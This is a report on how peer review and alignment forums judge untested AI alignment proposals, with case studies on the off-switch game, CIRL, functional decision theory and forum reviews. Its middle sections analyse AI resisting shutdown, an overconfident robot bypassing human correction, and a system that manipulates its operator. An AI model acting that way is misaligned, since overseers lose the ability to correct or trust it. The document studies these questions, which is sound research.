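# How well peer review judges AI alignment proposals that have not been tested

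## Untested alignment proposals and the ways they are reviewed

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers mostly train these systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their goals, so a system can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. The problem gets harder when a system is more capable than its overseers, because they can no longer judge its work just by looking at it. Researchers have proposed many ways to train, supervise or design such systems, and have published many of these proposals without any experiments.

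In this report, an untested proposal is a design, method or theory for alignment that its authors published without experiments on a working system. It may still contain proofs, and it may be falsifiable, meaning that an observation, counterexample or proof could count against it. The person who decides whether it deserves other people's time and money may be a journal editor, a conference reviewer, a member of an online forum or an expert hired by a funder.

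### Three kinds of proposal

Formal models with theorems are the easiest proposals to check, at least in part. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot does not know u, the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of u over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows u and stops the action exactly when u is negative, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than either. For example, if the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4, acting at once yields 1 on average, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 3. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. Anyone can check this algebra by hand, but it does not show whether real people judge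 that well or whether a real system would reason this way.

Protocols and architectures described in words give a reviewer less to check. In iterated amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with this more capable assistant. To assess the proposal, a reviewer has to imagine how it could fail. For example, some questions might not split into easier ones, or small errors might accumulate over the rounds.

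Conceptual arguments and research agendas are the loosest group. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, for example, is a mathematical research programme aimed at provable guarantees for safe agents. A reviewer of an agenda is largely judging whether work that nobody has done yet will succeed, although parts of an agenda may become specific enough to check, as Kosoy's did with a mathematical framework called infra-Bayesianism. All three kinds can qualify for the Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026. Its editors will consider theorems, protocols with worked-out guarantees, and conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". They reject agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

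### Why the experiments are missing

Some alignment proposals are untested because nobody has run the experiments. Either the authors had no money for computing, or they regarded the theory as their contribution and left the testing to others. In these cases, the authors could supply an experiment if a reviewer asked for one.

Other proposals can be tested only on weaker stand-ins. In 2018 Christiano and two co-authors tried iterated amplification on small algorithmic problems, with a simple program in place of a person. Such results are hard to interpret. A method that works on a toy problem may fail when the system is more capable than its overseer, and a method that fails may have failed because the stand-in was too weak.

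Other proposals concern systems that do not exist, such as an AI that outperforms people at everything, including deception, or an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power, which nobody could build. A reviewer who demands an experiment is in effect asking for a different paper, because these proposals can be judged only by proofs, counterexamples and arguments.

The reason a proposal is untested can change while its text stays the same. A 2016 protocol that needed an assistant able to break a question into parts could not be tested then because no such assistant existed. One exists today, so if the protocol is still untested, it is because nobody has made the effort to test it.

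### How each venue decides

At a journal, an editor decides on the advice of reviewers. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which launched in 2022, describes its process in its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. Authors submit an anonymous manuscript through OpenReview, a website that hosts papers and their reviews. Within a week the journal assigns an action editor, who can reject the paper at once or recruit at least three reviewers. The reviewers write their reports without seeing one another's. The authors reply and revise, the reviewers make their recommendations after at least two weeks of discussion, and the action editor decides. The decision depends on whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. A paper without experiments can still be accepted, because TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*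 allow authors to close a gap between claim and evidence by claiming less.

*2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days from submission to decision for papers of conference length. TMLR accepted 51% of submissions, or 69% excluding those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. Zachary Robertson's *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (2026) covers 4,865 papers and reports a median of 45 days between the third review and the decision, where the journal's own guidance implies at most 35. The rejection rate stayed between 27% and 31% however long authors waited. Unusually, TMLR's readers can see the reviews, the discussion and the rejected manuscripts, whereas readers of a journal with confidential review learn only that a paper was accepted.

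A machine learning conference runs a similar sequence for thousands of papers at once, on fixed dates. NeurIPS, one of the largest, took papers until 6 May 2026 and scheduled its decisions for 24 September, 141 days later. Reviewers had four weeks to write. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then drafted a summary judgement, the authors responded, and two weeks of discussion followed, the second without the authors. According to the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 6. The scores alone do not decide the outcome, because the area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program", according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).

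The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for 2026 forbid reviewers to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments. A category called "Concept & Feasibility" accepts ideas too large to validate in one paper, provided they are still strongly supported. Position papers, which argue for a view and report no new results, have their own track. It is less certain how closely reviewers read. The guidelines ask reviewers of theory to examine the core arguments but do not expect them to verify every line of a proof, and the workload is heavy. At ICLR, a conference of similar size, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 meeting, about four each. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all valid submissions; of the papers that stayed in until a decision, 39% were accepted. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee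 Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) gives a rate of 24.5% for the main track of NeurIPS in 2025.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. It publishes rejected papers and their reviews only if the authors choose to release them, so there is little public record to search for good ideas that the conference rejected.

Workshops, one-day meetings attached to a conference, are more lenient about papers but stricter about topics. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026, and a workshop on a topic must be accepted before anyone can submit a paper to it. The organisers find their own reviewers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) asks for three reviews per paper and suggests a calendar that leaves about a month between submission and decision. The papers are work in progress and do not enter the conference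 proceedings, so authors can submit a fuller version elsewhere. Organisers choose whether to post the accepted papers, so an outsider may see only a title in the programme.

Preprint servers do little to review proposals. On arXiv, the main one for this field, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check that a submission has the form of scholarly work, belongs to the subject and is of some interest to it. They do not referee the argument or send the author comments, and a paper usually appears within days. Research agendas are still harder to post than theorems. Moderators may decline research proposals, and The Decoder reported that since 2025 the computer science section has taken position papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. A paper's presence on the server is not evidence that anyone besides the author has followed its reasoning.

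The Alignment Forum, where researchers post and discuss much alignment theory, screens contributors more than individual posts. According to the 2021 version of its *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members can post without review and promote other people's posts. Outsiders' submissions enter a queue, and they receive a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is negative. Meanwhile, the post is already public on LessWrong, the larger forum whose team runs the Alignment Forum, and the administrators consider its reception there. Posts continue to be judged after publication through votes and comments that everyone can read.

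Admission to membership is harder to observe. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone involved in setting up the forum conceded that the process is not public and probably overlooks some deserving people. The commenter also recalled that researchers had almost unanimously refused to join a fully open forum because they expected low quality. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that only the most popular work on such sites gets deep expert review. They have a rival venue to promote, but the forum's rules indeed don't require anyone to read a given post closely.

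### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is the degree to which different reviewers reach the same verdict on the same paper. Validity is the degree to which their verdicts match how good the work turns out to be. For example, two reviewers who like mathematics might judge ten proposals, five of which would work, and both accept the five with the most equations. Of those five, two would work and three would not. The reviewers agree on all ten, so their reliability is perfect. But they are right about only four, the two good proposals they accepted and the two bad ones they rejected, while coin flips would be right about five on average.

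Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate they can be. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a paper, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the papers, their average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − d/2, so two reviewers who disagree on four papers in ten can average at most 80% accuracy.

An organiser can measure the reliability of reviews of untested proposals this year by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Measuring validity, however, requires knowing how the work turned out, which nobody knows yet for a method that awaits a future system. Researchers have to use partial substitutes, such as whether a proof survived checking or whether a later test on a weaker system went as predicted. A formal model's theorem and assumptions may also need separate judgements, since the theorem can be correct even if the assumptions fit no system that anyone will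 build.

### Two errors and what they cost

A reviewer can reject a promising proposal or accept an empty one. Most authors can still post a rejected proposal somewhere, but they may lose readers, funding or a job, and the field may take up a useful method years late. There is reason to think reviewers do reject promising proposals, since the NeurIPS handbook warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". Accepting an empty proposal wastes the time of everyone who builds on it, and can do worse harm if a developer relies on a safeguard that does not work.

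Whether it is worse to reject a sound proposal or to accept an empty one depends on how the verdict will be used. Let q be the reviewer's probability that a proposal is sound, R the harm from rejecting a sound one, and A the harm from accepting an empty one. Accepting is better when qR exceeds (1 − q)A, or equivalently when q exceeds A/(A + R). Suppose researchers use the verdict only to decide what to read, and missing a good idea is 20 times as bad as wasting an afternoon. The reviewer should then accept any proposal with more than about a 5% chance of being sound. If a company will instead deploy a powerful system based on the verdict, and false assurance is 20 times as bad as delay, the threshold rises to about 95%. These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but no plausible figures would make one threshold right for both uses.

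Each venue has in effect already chosen whether to risk rejecting sound work or accepting flawed work. NeurIPS rejects three in four papers, and the Alignment Forum accepts "some false negatives" to keep the site readable, while arXiv lets through nearly every theorem that looks competent and leaves readers to judge it. Acceptance by any of them can be cited in a funding application or a company's safety case, where the consequences of an error are quite different from those the venue had in mind. We therefore need to know how often reviewers of untested alignment proposals make each error, and whether any way of organising review reduces the more harmful ones.

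## The view that academic peer review should judge alignment proposals

One way to get better verdicts on untested alignment proposals is to put them through academic peer review, like most other research. On this view, authors should submit their proposals to established journals and conferences, and funders, officials and companies should not act on a proposal until independent referees have approved it. Defenders admit that referees accept some bad work and reject some good work, but they argue that nobody has shown that forum votes, or any other method, would do better.

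### The case for outside referees

The case for academic review starts from the independence of its referees. Researchers who post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum mostly read and vote on one another's work, and they share premises that few outsiders have examined. Defenders of academic review describe how a weak claim can take hold in such a group. Somebody writes a post that makes the claim intuitive, and readers decide it is worth looking into. Others hear it discussed so often that they find it plausible. Eventually people build research on it, although nobody has defended it rigorously. An outside referee has not heard the claim repeated for years and is more likely to ask for the missing argument.

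Defenders of peer review use two claims about AI catastrophe as their main example. In 2022 Michael Cohen and two co-authors argued in *AI Magazine*, a refereed publication, that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners (systems trained to maximise a reward) would very likely kill everyone under certain conditions. Many alignment researchers believed something similar about systems trained only to imitate people, but in early 2023 the defenders knew of no refereed paper or academic book that argued for this. They concluded that the alignment community had accepted the claim too easily. The lack of such a publication is weak evidence that the claim is false, because researchers who consider peer review a waste of time would not have written one whether or not it was true.

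An editor can also refuse to publish a paper until its author answers the referees. On a forum, an author can stop responding several replies into a dispute. The post stays up, and hardly anyone reads the exchange.

People outside the field need a way to judge proposals without following the mathematics. A minister or a foundation cannot tell whether 200 upvotes came from experts or enthusiasts, but can find out what sort of people review for a well-known journal. The publication of Cohen's 2022 paper also helps the defenders' case, because it shows that an alarming conclusion about AI can pass peer review at a mainstream venue.

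The defenders' boldest argument is based on how widely peer review has been adopted. Many communities have wanted a reliable way to sort true claims from false ones, nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments rely on it where they can. Defenders conclude that a small new field is probably overconfident if it expects to do better by reasoning from scratch. They do not think complaints about delay weaken this argument, because checking difficult work takes a lot of time and effort under any system, and somebody has to do it.

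Critics answer that an institution can spread without working well. Universities reward refereed publications, so researchers keep submitting to journals whether or not the referees catch errors, and a better system would struggle to replace them. Widespread adoption is evidence of accuracy only if inaccurate institutions tend to be replaced, and it is hard to see why a journal would be replaced for misjudging an alignment proposal that nobody can test for twenty years. Defenders reply by asking what the alternative is. Neither side has produced the comparison that would settle the matter, in which referees and a forum judge the same proposals and both sets of judgments are scored against what happened later.

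The defenders also define peer review broadly. They count physicists' acceptance of general relativity as peer review because everyone competent to follow the theory came to agree on it, even though Einstein's papers did not go through modern refereeing. This makes the historical claim easier to defend but peer review harder to distinguish from forum discussion. If agreement among competent readers counts as peer review, a forum with enough competent and independent readers would qualify. The dispute is then about who reads the Alignment Forum, and the defenders argue that too few commenters are experts and too many share the author's assumptions.

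Another objection is that the field would never have started if everyone had waited for referees. Defenders reply that investigating an idea is different from accepting it. They say researchers should pursue unreviewed claims that would matter if true and try to turn them into papers that ordinary referees can assess, while decision-makers should wait for those papers. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a verdict used to choose what to read needs a much lower threshold than one used to deploy a system. It also makes the view easier to defend, because referees only have to stop most of the empty ideas before anyone relies on them, rather than recognise every good one.

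Forum readers can also neglect work that referees have accepted. In 2020 Cohen and Marcus Hutter published a theorem at COLT, a leading conference on the theory of machine learning, about an agent that learns partly from a human mentor. If its designers set one parameter high enough, the agent will not aim to kill everyone and will still perform at least as well as the mentor. The Alignment Forum post about it drew 22 upvotes and one comment. A reader who had taught some of Cohen's work thought the muted response was fair, because the proof needs an agent that updates its beliefs in a particular way and whose initial beliefs include the truth about the world. The reader thought academic theory usually goes wrong this way, with authors adding assumptions until they can prove something, by which point the result has little bearing on real systems. Cohen conceded that nobody could run the agent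 as designed, but replied that computer scientists routinely make intractable algorithms practical. They disagreed more about the theorem's importance than about the theorem itself, and importance is harder for a referee to settle.

### What carried the shutdown papers through review

Several proposals without substantial experiments have passed academic review, and some of them concern whether an AI system will let people switch it off. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), published at NeurIPS in 2016, defines a game between a person, who knows what is valuable, and a robot, which does not know but receives the same payoff as the person. The motivating example is a vacuum robot. Its designers reward it for cleaning up dirt, so it maximises the reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In the CIRL game the robot gains nothing by doing this, because its payoff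 is what the person values. The best strategies can involve the person actively teaching and the robot actively learning.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, appeared the same year at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. It considers a learning system that might learn the wrong lesson when people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that certain learning methods, which can work out the best policy while following a different one, still arrive at the policy they would have learned without interruptions. The proof assumes a limit on how often people interrupt.

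Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the CIRL idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, which they posted in November 2016 and which IJCAI, a general AI conference, published in 2017. More recently, philosophers have also written about shutdown. In *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often accept a loss to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down.

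These papers mostly restated a worry in terms their referees already knew. People had argued informally for years about whether a machine would resist being switched off. In 2008 Steve Omohundro pointed out that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, and in 2015 *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by Nate Soares and three co-authors, tried to formalise the problem. Its best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got further by treating a person's decision about whether to switch the robot off as information about what that person wants. They then used a standard result, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. They also compared the robot to an employee under an incomplete contract, a problem economists have studied for decades. A referee who thought the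 danger from advanced AI was exaggerated could still check the proof and judge whether the model was interesting.

Goldstein and Robinson's paper shows that a proposal can also pass peer review on conceptual argument, at least in philosophy. In computer science, the accepted papers had theorems. That may mean theorems make proposals better, or only that referees can check theorems. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, because it consists almost entirely of accepted papers.

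### What the off-switch result guarantees

Suppose the action in the off-switch game is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The average value is then −2 for acting at once, 0 for switching off, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for waiting for a rational person's decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of the next best option. For a rational person, writing U for the value of the action, their theorem gives

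Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

Here the incentive is min(10 × 0.6, 20 × 0.4) = min(6, 8) = 6. Waiting beats switching off by 6 because the robot keeps the good outcomes it would otherwise forgo, and it beats acting by 8 because the person prevents the harm. The incentive is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result holds even with a fair amount of human error. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value turns out to be, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. Waiting is still the robot's best choice as long as the person errs less than about 43% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favorable model of error, in which people seldom make mistakes when much is at stake. They accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving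 car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

All of this depends on the paper's assumption that the robot starts with the correct probabilities. Ryan Carey later objected, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that a wrong prior breaks the guarantee. With the same numbers, this can happen if, for example, the designers mistakenly build a robot that is 99% confident the action is worth +10. It calculates that acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. If the person errs 5% of the time, it values waiting at 9.9 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.05, or about 9.4, so it acts. On the true probabilities, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 5.3. A robot with correct beliefs would defer to a person who was wrong up to about 43% of the time, but the overconfident one bypasses anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

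Overconfidence about the action does not by itself make the robot prefer acting to waiting. If the robot rightly believes that the person never errs, waiting cannot look worse to it than acting, however skewed its other beliefs are. A robot that is completely certain about the action is indifferent between the two, and the slightest doubt about the person's judgement then makes it prefer to act. Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

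A robot can also be wrong about how people respond to it. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, contains a game in which an AI system may manipulate its operator before asking which of three actions, numbered 0 to 2, the operator wants. One kind of operator reports the next number up when manipulated, with 2 wrapping round to 0. Another kind always reports accurately. If a CIRL system assigns a higher probability to the first kind, its only optimal policy is to manipulate the operator and then correct for the distortion by choosing the number below the one reported. If the operator is in fact the second kind, the system always chooses the wrong action.

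Other theorists quickly found the original model too narrow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls its assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and of human error typically unrealistic. The paper works out what the robot will do for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

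None of these papers overturned the theorem that the IJCAI reviewers accepted. The authors stated their assumption about the prior, left the effects of a misspecified model to future work, and warned that an agent overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct". The reviewers therefore accepted a valid conditional statement and judged that the model deserved attention. They did not certify that anyone could build a robot whose beliefs met the condition, and the paper gave them no basis for doing so.

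The abstract concludes that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs". This is an engineering claim, and the theorem supports it only if designers can get the robot's beliefs roughly right. A strict referee might have asked for that condition to appear in the abstract, because readers outside the field may read only that. A company that cited the paper's acceptance as evidence that its own system would permit shutdown would be relying on the engineering claim, which no reviewer had tested. The company might also miss Carey's objection, because machine learning conferences have no established way to publish refutations of papers they have accepted, although some researchers have proposed a track for them.

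### A rejection with the referee's report attached

Referee reports on rejected papers normally stay private, but one on functional decision theory (FDT) is public in edited form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set out FDT in a 2017 preprint. Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose, and MIRI worked on it as part of agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoners that it hoped would help make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares sent a paper on FDT to a philosophy journal. The decision theorist Schwarz, one of the referees, published the edited report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on his website.

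Suppose you could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Under causal decision theory, the most popular academic account, you consider what your choice will bring about, so you pay. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if FDT recommended paying. Blackmailers would then target people who follow FDT, so the agent refuses, even though the blackmail has already happened. Schwarz called this recommendation "insane", but said that this was not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also said it was no reason to reject the paper, because published papers rarely convince him.

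He instead judged the paper by four standards for a philosophy paper: it should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly placed in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first.

Schwarz's most serious complaint was that the paper does not define a calculation FDT needs. FDT's recommendation in a given problem is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. To compare its options, an agent has to suppose that FDT recommends something it does not, which is a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the agent could derive both that the blackmailer would stay away and that the blackmailer would come. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz was worried that they said so little about it, and that they claimed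 an established theorem supporting causal decision theory could easily be adapted to FDT. By his reading, FDT violates the theorem's first two conditions.

Other complaints were easier to act on. The paper did not mention two earlier theories that closely resemble FDT, one by Justin Fisher and one by David Gauthier. It attributed to rival theories views that their leading defenders do not hold. It repeatedly claimed that FDT agents do better than others, although this depends on how one measures performance. An agent known to follow FDT will face less blackmail over a lifetime, but once an agent is being blackmailed, it does better by paying. Schwarz also suggested repairing the theory by dropping the claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and defining it entirely in terms of what FDT recommends.

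Schwarz's report is good evidence that outside referees can find real faults in a proposal with no experiments. He rejected the theory but separated his disagreement from his assessment of the paper, and several of his points can be checked against the literature. The final decision is less informative. Schwarz recommended that the authors be allowed to resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. He thought it could probably have been published eventually, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. At that rate, they reject most competent papers too.

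He denied that the authors' status as outsiders had counted against them, and later events give this some support. In 2020 a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT by Soares and the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Having a co-author who knew what philosophers expect may have helped. That is consistent with his diagnosis that presentation was the main problem, but it also suggests that researchers without such a colleague face a higher barrier.

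The public argument that followed was mostly about blackmail. One reader on LessWrong replied that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose refusal ensures that the real one is left alone. Schwarz answered that the reader had misunderstood him. He said he had claimed that the theory was counterintuitive, that he found the arguments for it unpersuasive, and that the paper was formally underdeveloped and badly presented. The philosopher William MacAskill also posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong to help explain why academics and the forum's regulars disagreed. He apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be. Forum readers got expert criticism of the theory only because two academics volunteered it. If the journal's usual confidentiality had held, only the editors and authors would have seen the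 more careful of the two critiques.

### Position papers and the arXiv rule

Many alignment proposals contain no theorems and are not written for philosophy journals. For computer scientists, the natural format for such a proposal is a position paper. In October 2025, arXiv announced that computer science position papers must be accepted through peer review before they are submitted to arXiv. Authors must document the acceptance, and workshop review generally does not count.

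arXiv's reasons, as the technology news site 404 Media reported them, were about volume. Language models had made papers without new results quick to write, and the computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles, or literature surveys, every month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. Moderators had never been obliged to take review articles and position papers, but used to admit some that were of academic interest and came from known researchers. They now leave that judgement to referees and spend their time on other submissions. So the rule puts the academic view into practice, but arXiv adopted it to save labour, and it is no evidence that referees judge arguments well.

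The rule makes conference tracks for position papers much more important. ICML, another of the largest machine learning conferences, opened one in 2024 because, it said, many important contributions did not fit the format of a conventional research paper. NeurIPS followed in 2025. At first, both conferences judged submissions mainly on whether the position deserved more exposure, even if the reviewer disagreed with it.

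The criteria have since become more demanding. For 2026, ICML requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", wording that its call did not include a year earlier. Papers must also answer at least one credible opposing view and identify who should do what next. NeurIPS asks for a central claim that can be stated in fewer than three sentences. It accepts support from reasoning alone, but requires claims about machine learning systems to rest on suitable technical research, and it warns that an urgent subject does not excuse a weak argument. It encourages a discussion of opposing views but does not require one. NeurIPS (2026) said separately that it was giving more weight to how well authors argue and less to whether a paper will start a conversation.

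Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, counted 657 submissions, of which the chairs rejected 140 without review. After withdrawals, 496 remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of them, about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. The chairs chose a small number so that they could promote each paper. They admitted turning away some excellent papers, including ones that needed too much specialised knowledge for a general discussion, which would also describe a good deal of alignment theory. About 35% of the reviewers did not respond, so the organisers had to find emergency replacements. If the arXiv rule had applied to those 496 papers, 456 would have needed another venue before arXiv would post them.

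The 2026 NeurIPS track received 969 submissions, which its chairs first screened for AI-written prose. The rules allowed AI tools for copy-editing but not for drafting. Using detection software and authors' own declarations, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and said they would reject another 123 unless the authors proved they had done the writing (NeurIPS, 2026). A sound argument in machine-written prose would have been rejected at this stage, before any referee had considered it.

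Academic conferences are open to work on alignment. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won the ICML prize for the best position paper of 2026 with a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. The judges valued the paper's real-world evidence, scope and proposals for limiting misuse (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). But their paper concerns the consequences of existing methods, and claims about those are easier to support with evidence than claims about a design for a system that does not exist.

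Position paper tracks may not accept an untested alignment protocol described in words. ICML sends papers whose message is that everyone should use the author's new method to its main track. Engelhardt and Gorman rejected many of these "semi-technical" papers at NeurIPS without review, on the grounds that technical reviewers were better placed to judge them. That rule is sensible when the authors have benchmark results, but an untested protocol would have to compete in the main track against papers that have them, and its authors would have to hope that reviewers follow the conference's instruction not to demand experiments.

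## The view that specialists on open forums judge them better

Alignment researchers can post an untested protocol on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong if it suits no conference, and many would choose the forums even if it did. They argue that commenters there judge such work better than conference referees, because the commenters know the problem and have seen earlier attempts at it fail. Forum readers can also respond within days and are willing to debate whether an approach matters.

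### What forum readers offer

In an online discussion in January 2023, the machine learning researcher Seb Farquhar listed reasons why alignment researchers avoid academic venues. The venues are slow, and a reply within four months counts as good. Few of their reviewers know alignment, so the reviewers complain about distractions. Many reviewers also make little effort. And many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, so they have bad experiences and stop submitting.

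The complaint about speed fits the figures for NeurIPS and TMLR. The complaint about format is weaker evidence that forums judge proposals better, because it concerns how authors present their work. Reviewers at a conference that rejects a badly presented paper may still be able to judge the idea, as Schwarz did with functional decision theory.

A better argument for the forums is that their readers tend to discuss whether the work is worth doing. Another participant in the 2023 discussion separated this question from whether the details are right, which forum comments tend to neglect. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said academic reviewers mostly do the reverse. They check that a paper tackles a problem academia already considers important and adds something new, and then turn to the details. That works in a settled field, but an alignment protocol can be free of internal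 errors and still be useless against the systems it is meant for. A referee who takes the importance of the problem for granted may never raise this.

Forums can also discuss ideas that are not ready for peer review. One contributor wanted to keep allowing such posts but let authors ask for harsher criticism once they were confident in a result. Readers would then try hard to find fault with the post, and "this seems true but not useful" would count as a valid objection.

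Farquhar did not think the forums were good enough. Some people had told him that alignment researchers get plenty of feedback from colleagues and forum readers, but he found this unlikely. He reasoned that criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant to receive and takes a lot of work to write, so researchers probably seek and give too little of it. He was considering a specialist journal with paid reviewers, and others later founded the Alignment Journal.

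### Two trial reviews

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to learn what peer review for alignment would look like by writing reviews themselves. They asked the forum's readers which posts to review and hoped to produce guidelines for an official process. One reader objected that public reviews might upset authors and discourage them from writing. The organisers replied that anyone who publishes research on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that they should warn authors first.

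Their first subject was a forecast rather than an alignment proposal. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a trillion times more computing power (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) would very probably be enough to build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. He used a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the probability at about 50%. Raising that figure to 80% and leaving the rest of the model unchanged gives a forecast of transformative AI by the late 2030s.

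The reviewers wrote that the argument's relevance depended mostly on whether 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power could become available soon. Kokotajlo replied in the comments under *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* that he neither assumed nor believed that it could. He argued that if 12 OOMs would almost certainly be enough, then 6 OOMs, which might arrive soon, were more likely to be enough than people thought. One reviewer admitted misreading a sentence but still saw no reason why the case for 12 should affect the odds for 6.

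A commenter then used a game to explain the problem. You toss two coins and score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3. If you divide the lost 25% between the other two scores in proportion, you get 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. The right answer is 50% for each, because the second coin doesn't affect the first. Similarly, evidence against needing more than 12 OOMs may leave the chance of needing fewer than 6 almost unchanged. Kokotajlo replied that this made "a fair amount of sense", although he still thought the chance for 6 should rise. So the three reviewers based their main objection on a misreading, and the open discussion corrected it and produced a better objection.

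Perret wrote the second review, of Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, an untested research agenda. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms roughly the way people learn a language, without a complete set of rules or a fully reliable teacher. The system would have to treat all feedback as fallible, including feedback about how to interpret feedback, which could lead to an infinite regress.

Perret summarised the post, identified its hypotheses and asked how it bore on the rest of the field. He objected that language is an awkward example of a norm, because no single ideal of correct usage covers both journalism and fiction, whose standards conflict. He also found that the post did not define "feedback" or "process", or argue that its requirements were critical for safety, although Demski made that argument in a later post. None of the suggested ways out of the regress satisfied him. For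 example, he thought a system that accepts feedback about its own learning process would depend heavily on its initial assumptions. Perret did not count this against the post, since an agenda only has to describe open problems. He concluded that he and his colleagues were "quite hopeful" about the research.

This is a competent referee's report, and several of its objections would help an author revise. But the reviewers did not have to accept or reject the agenda, or say what result in five years would show that their hopes were misplaced. The series appears to have stopped after this review, without producing the guidelines.

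### The annual vote

LessWrong has run a larger exercise since 2019, its Annual Review, which it calls "kind of like our site's peer review process". Each winter, members reassess posts that are one to two years old, when the excitement has faded and flaws have had time to appear. A post needs two preliminary votes to be discussed and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Members then use quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same post takes more points than the last.

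Participation in the review has grown. Ben Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of 430 eligible members voted on 75 posts in the first round. According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 363 members voted on the posts of 2024 and 94 wrote reviews. Of the 4,826 posts published that year, members nominated 671, and 196 (about 4% of all posts) received a review and a positive vote total. An alignment proposal that attracts little notice when it appears is therefore unlikely to be reassessed later.

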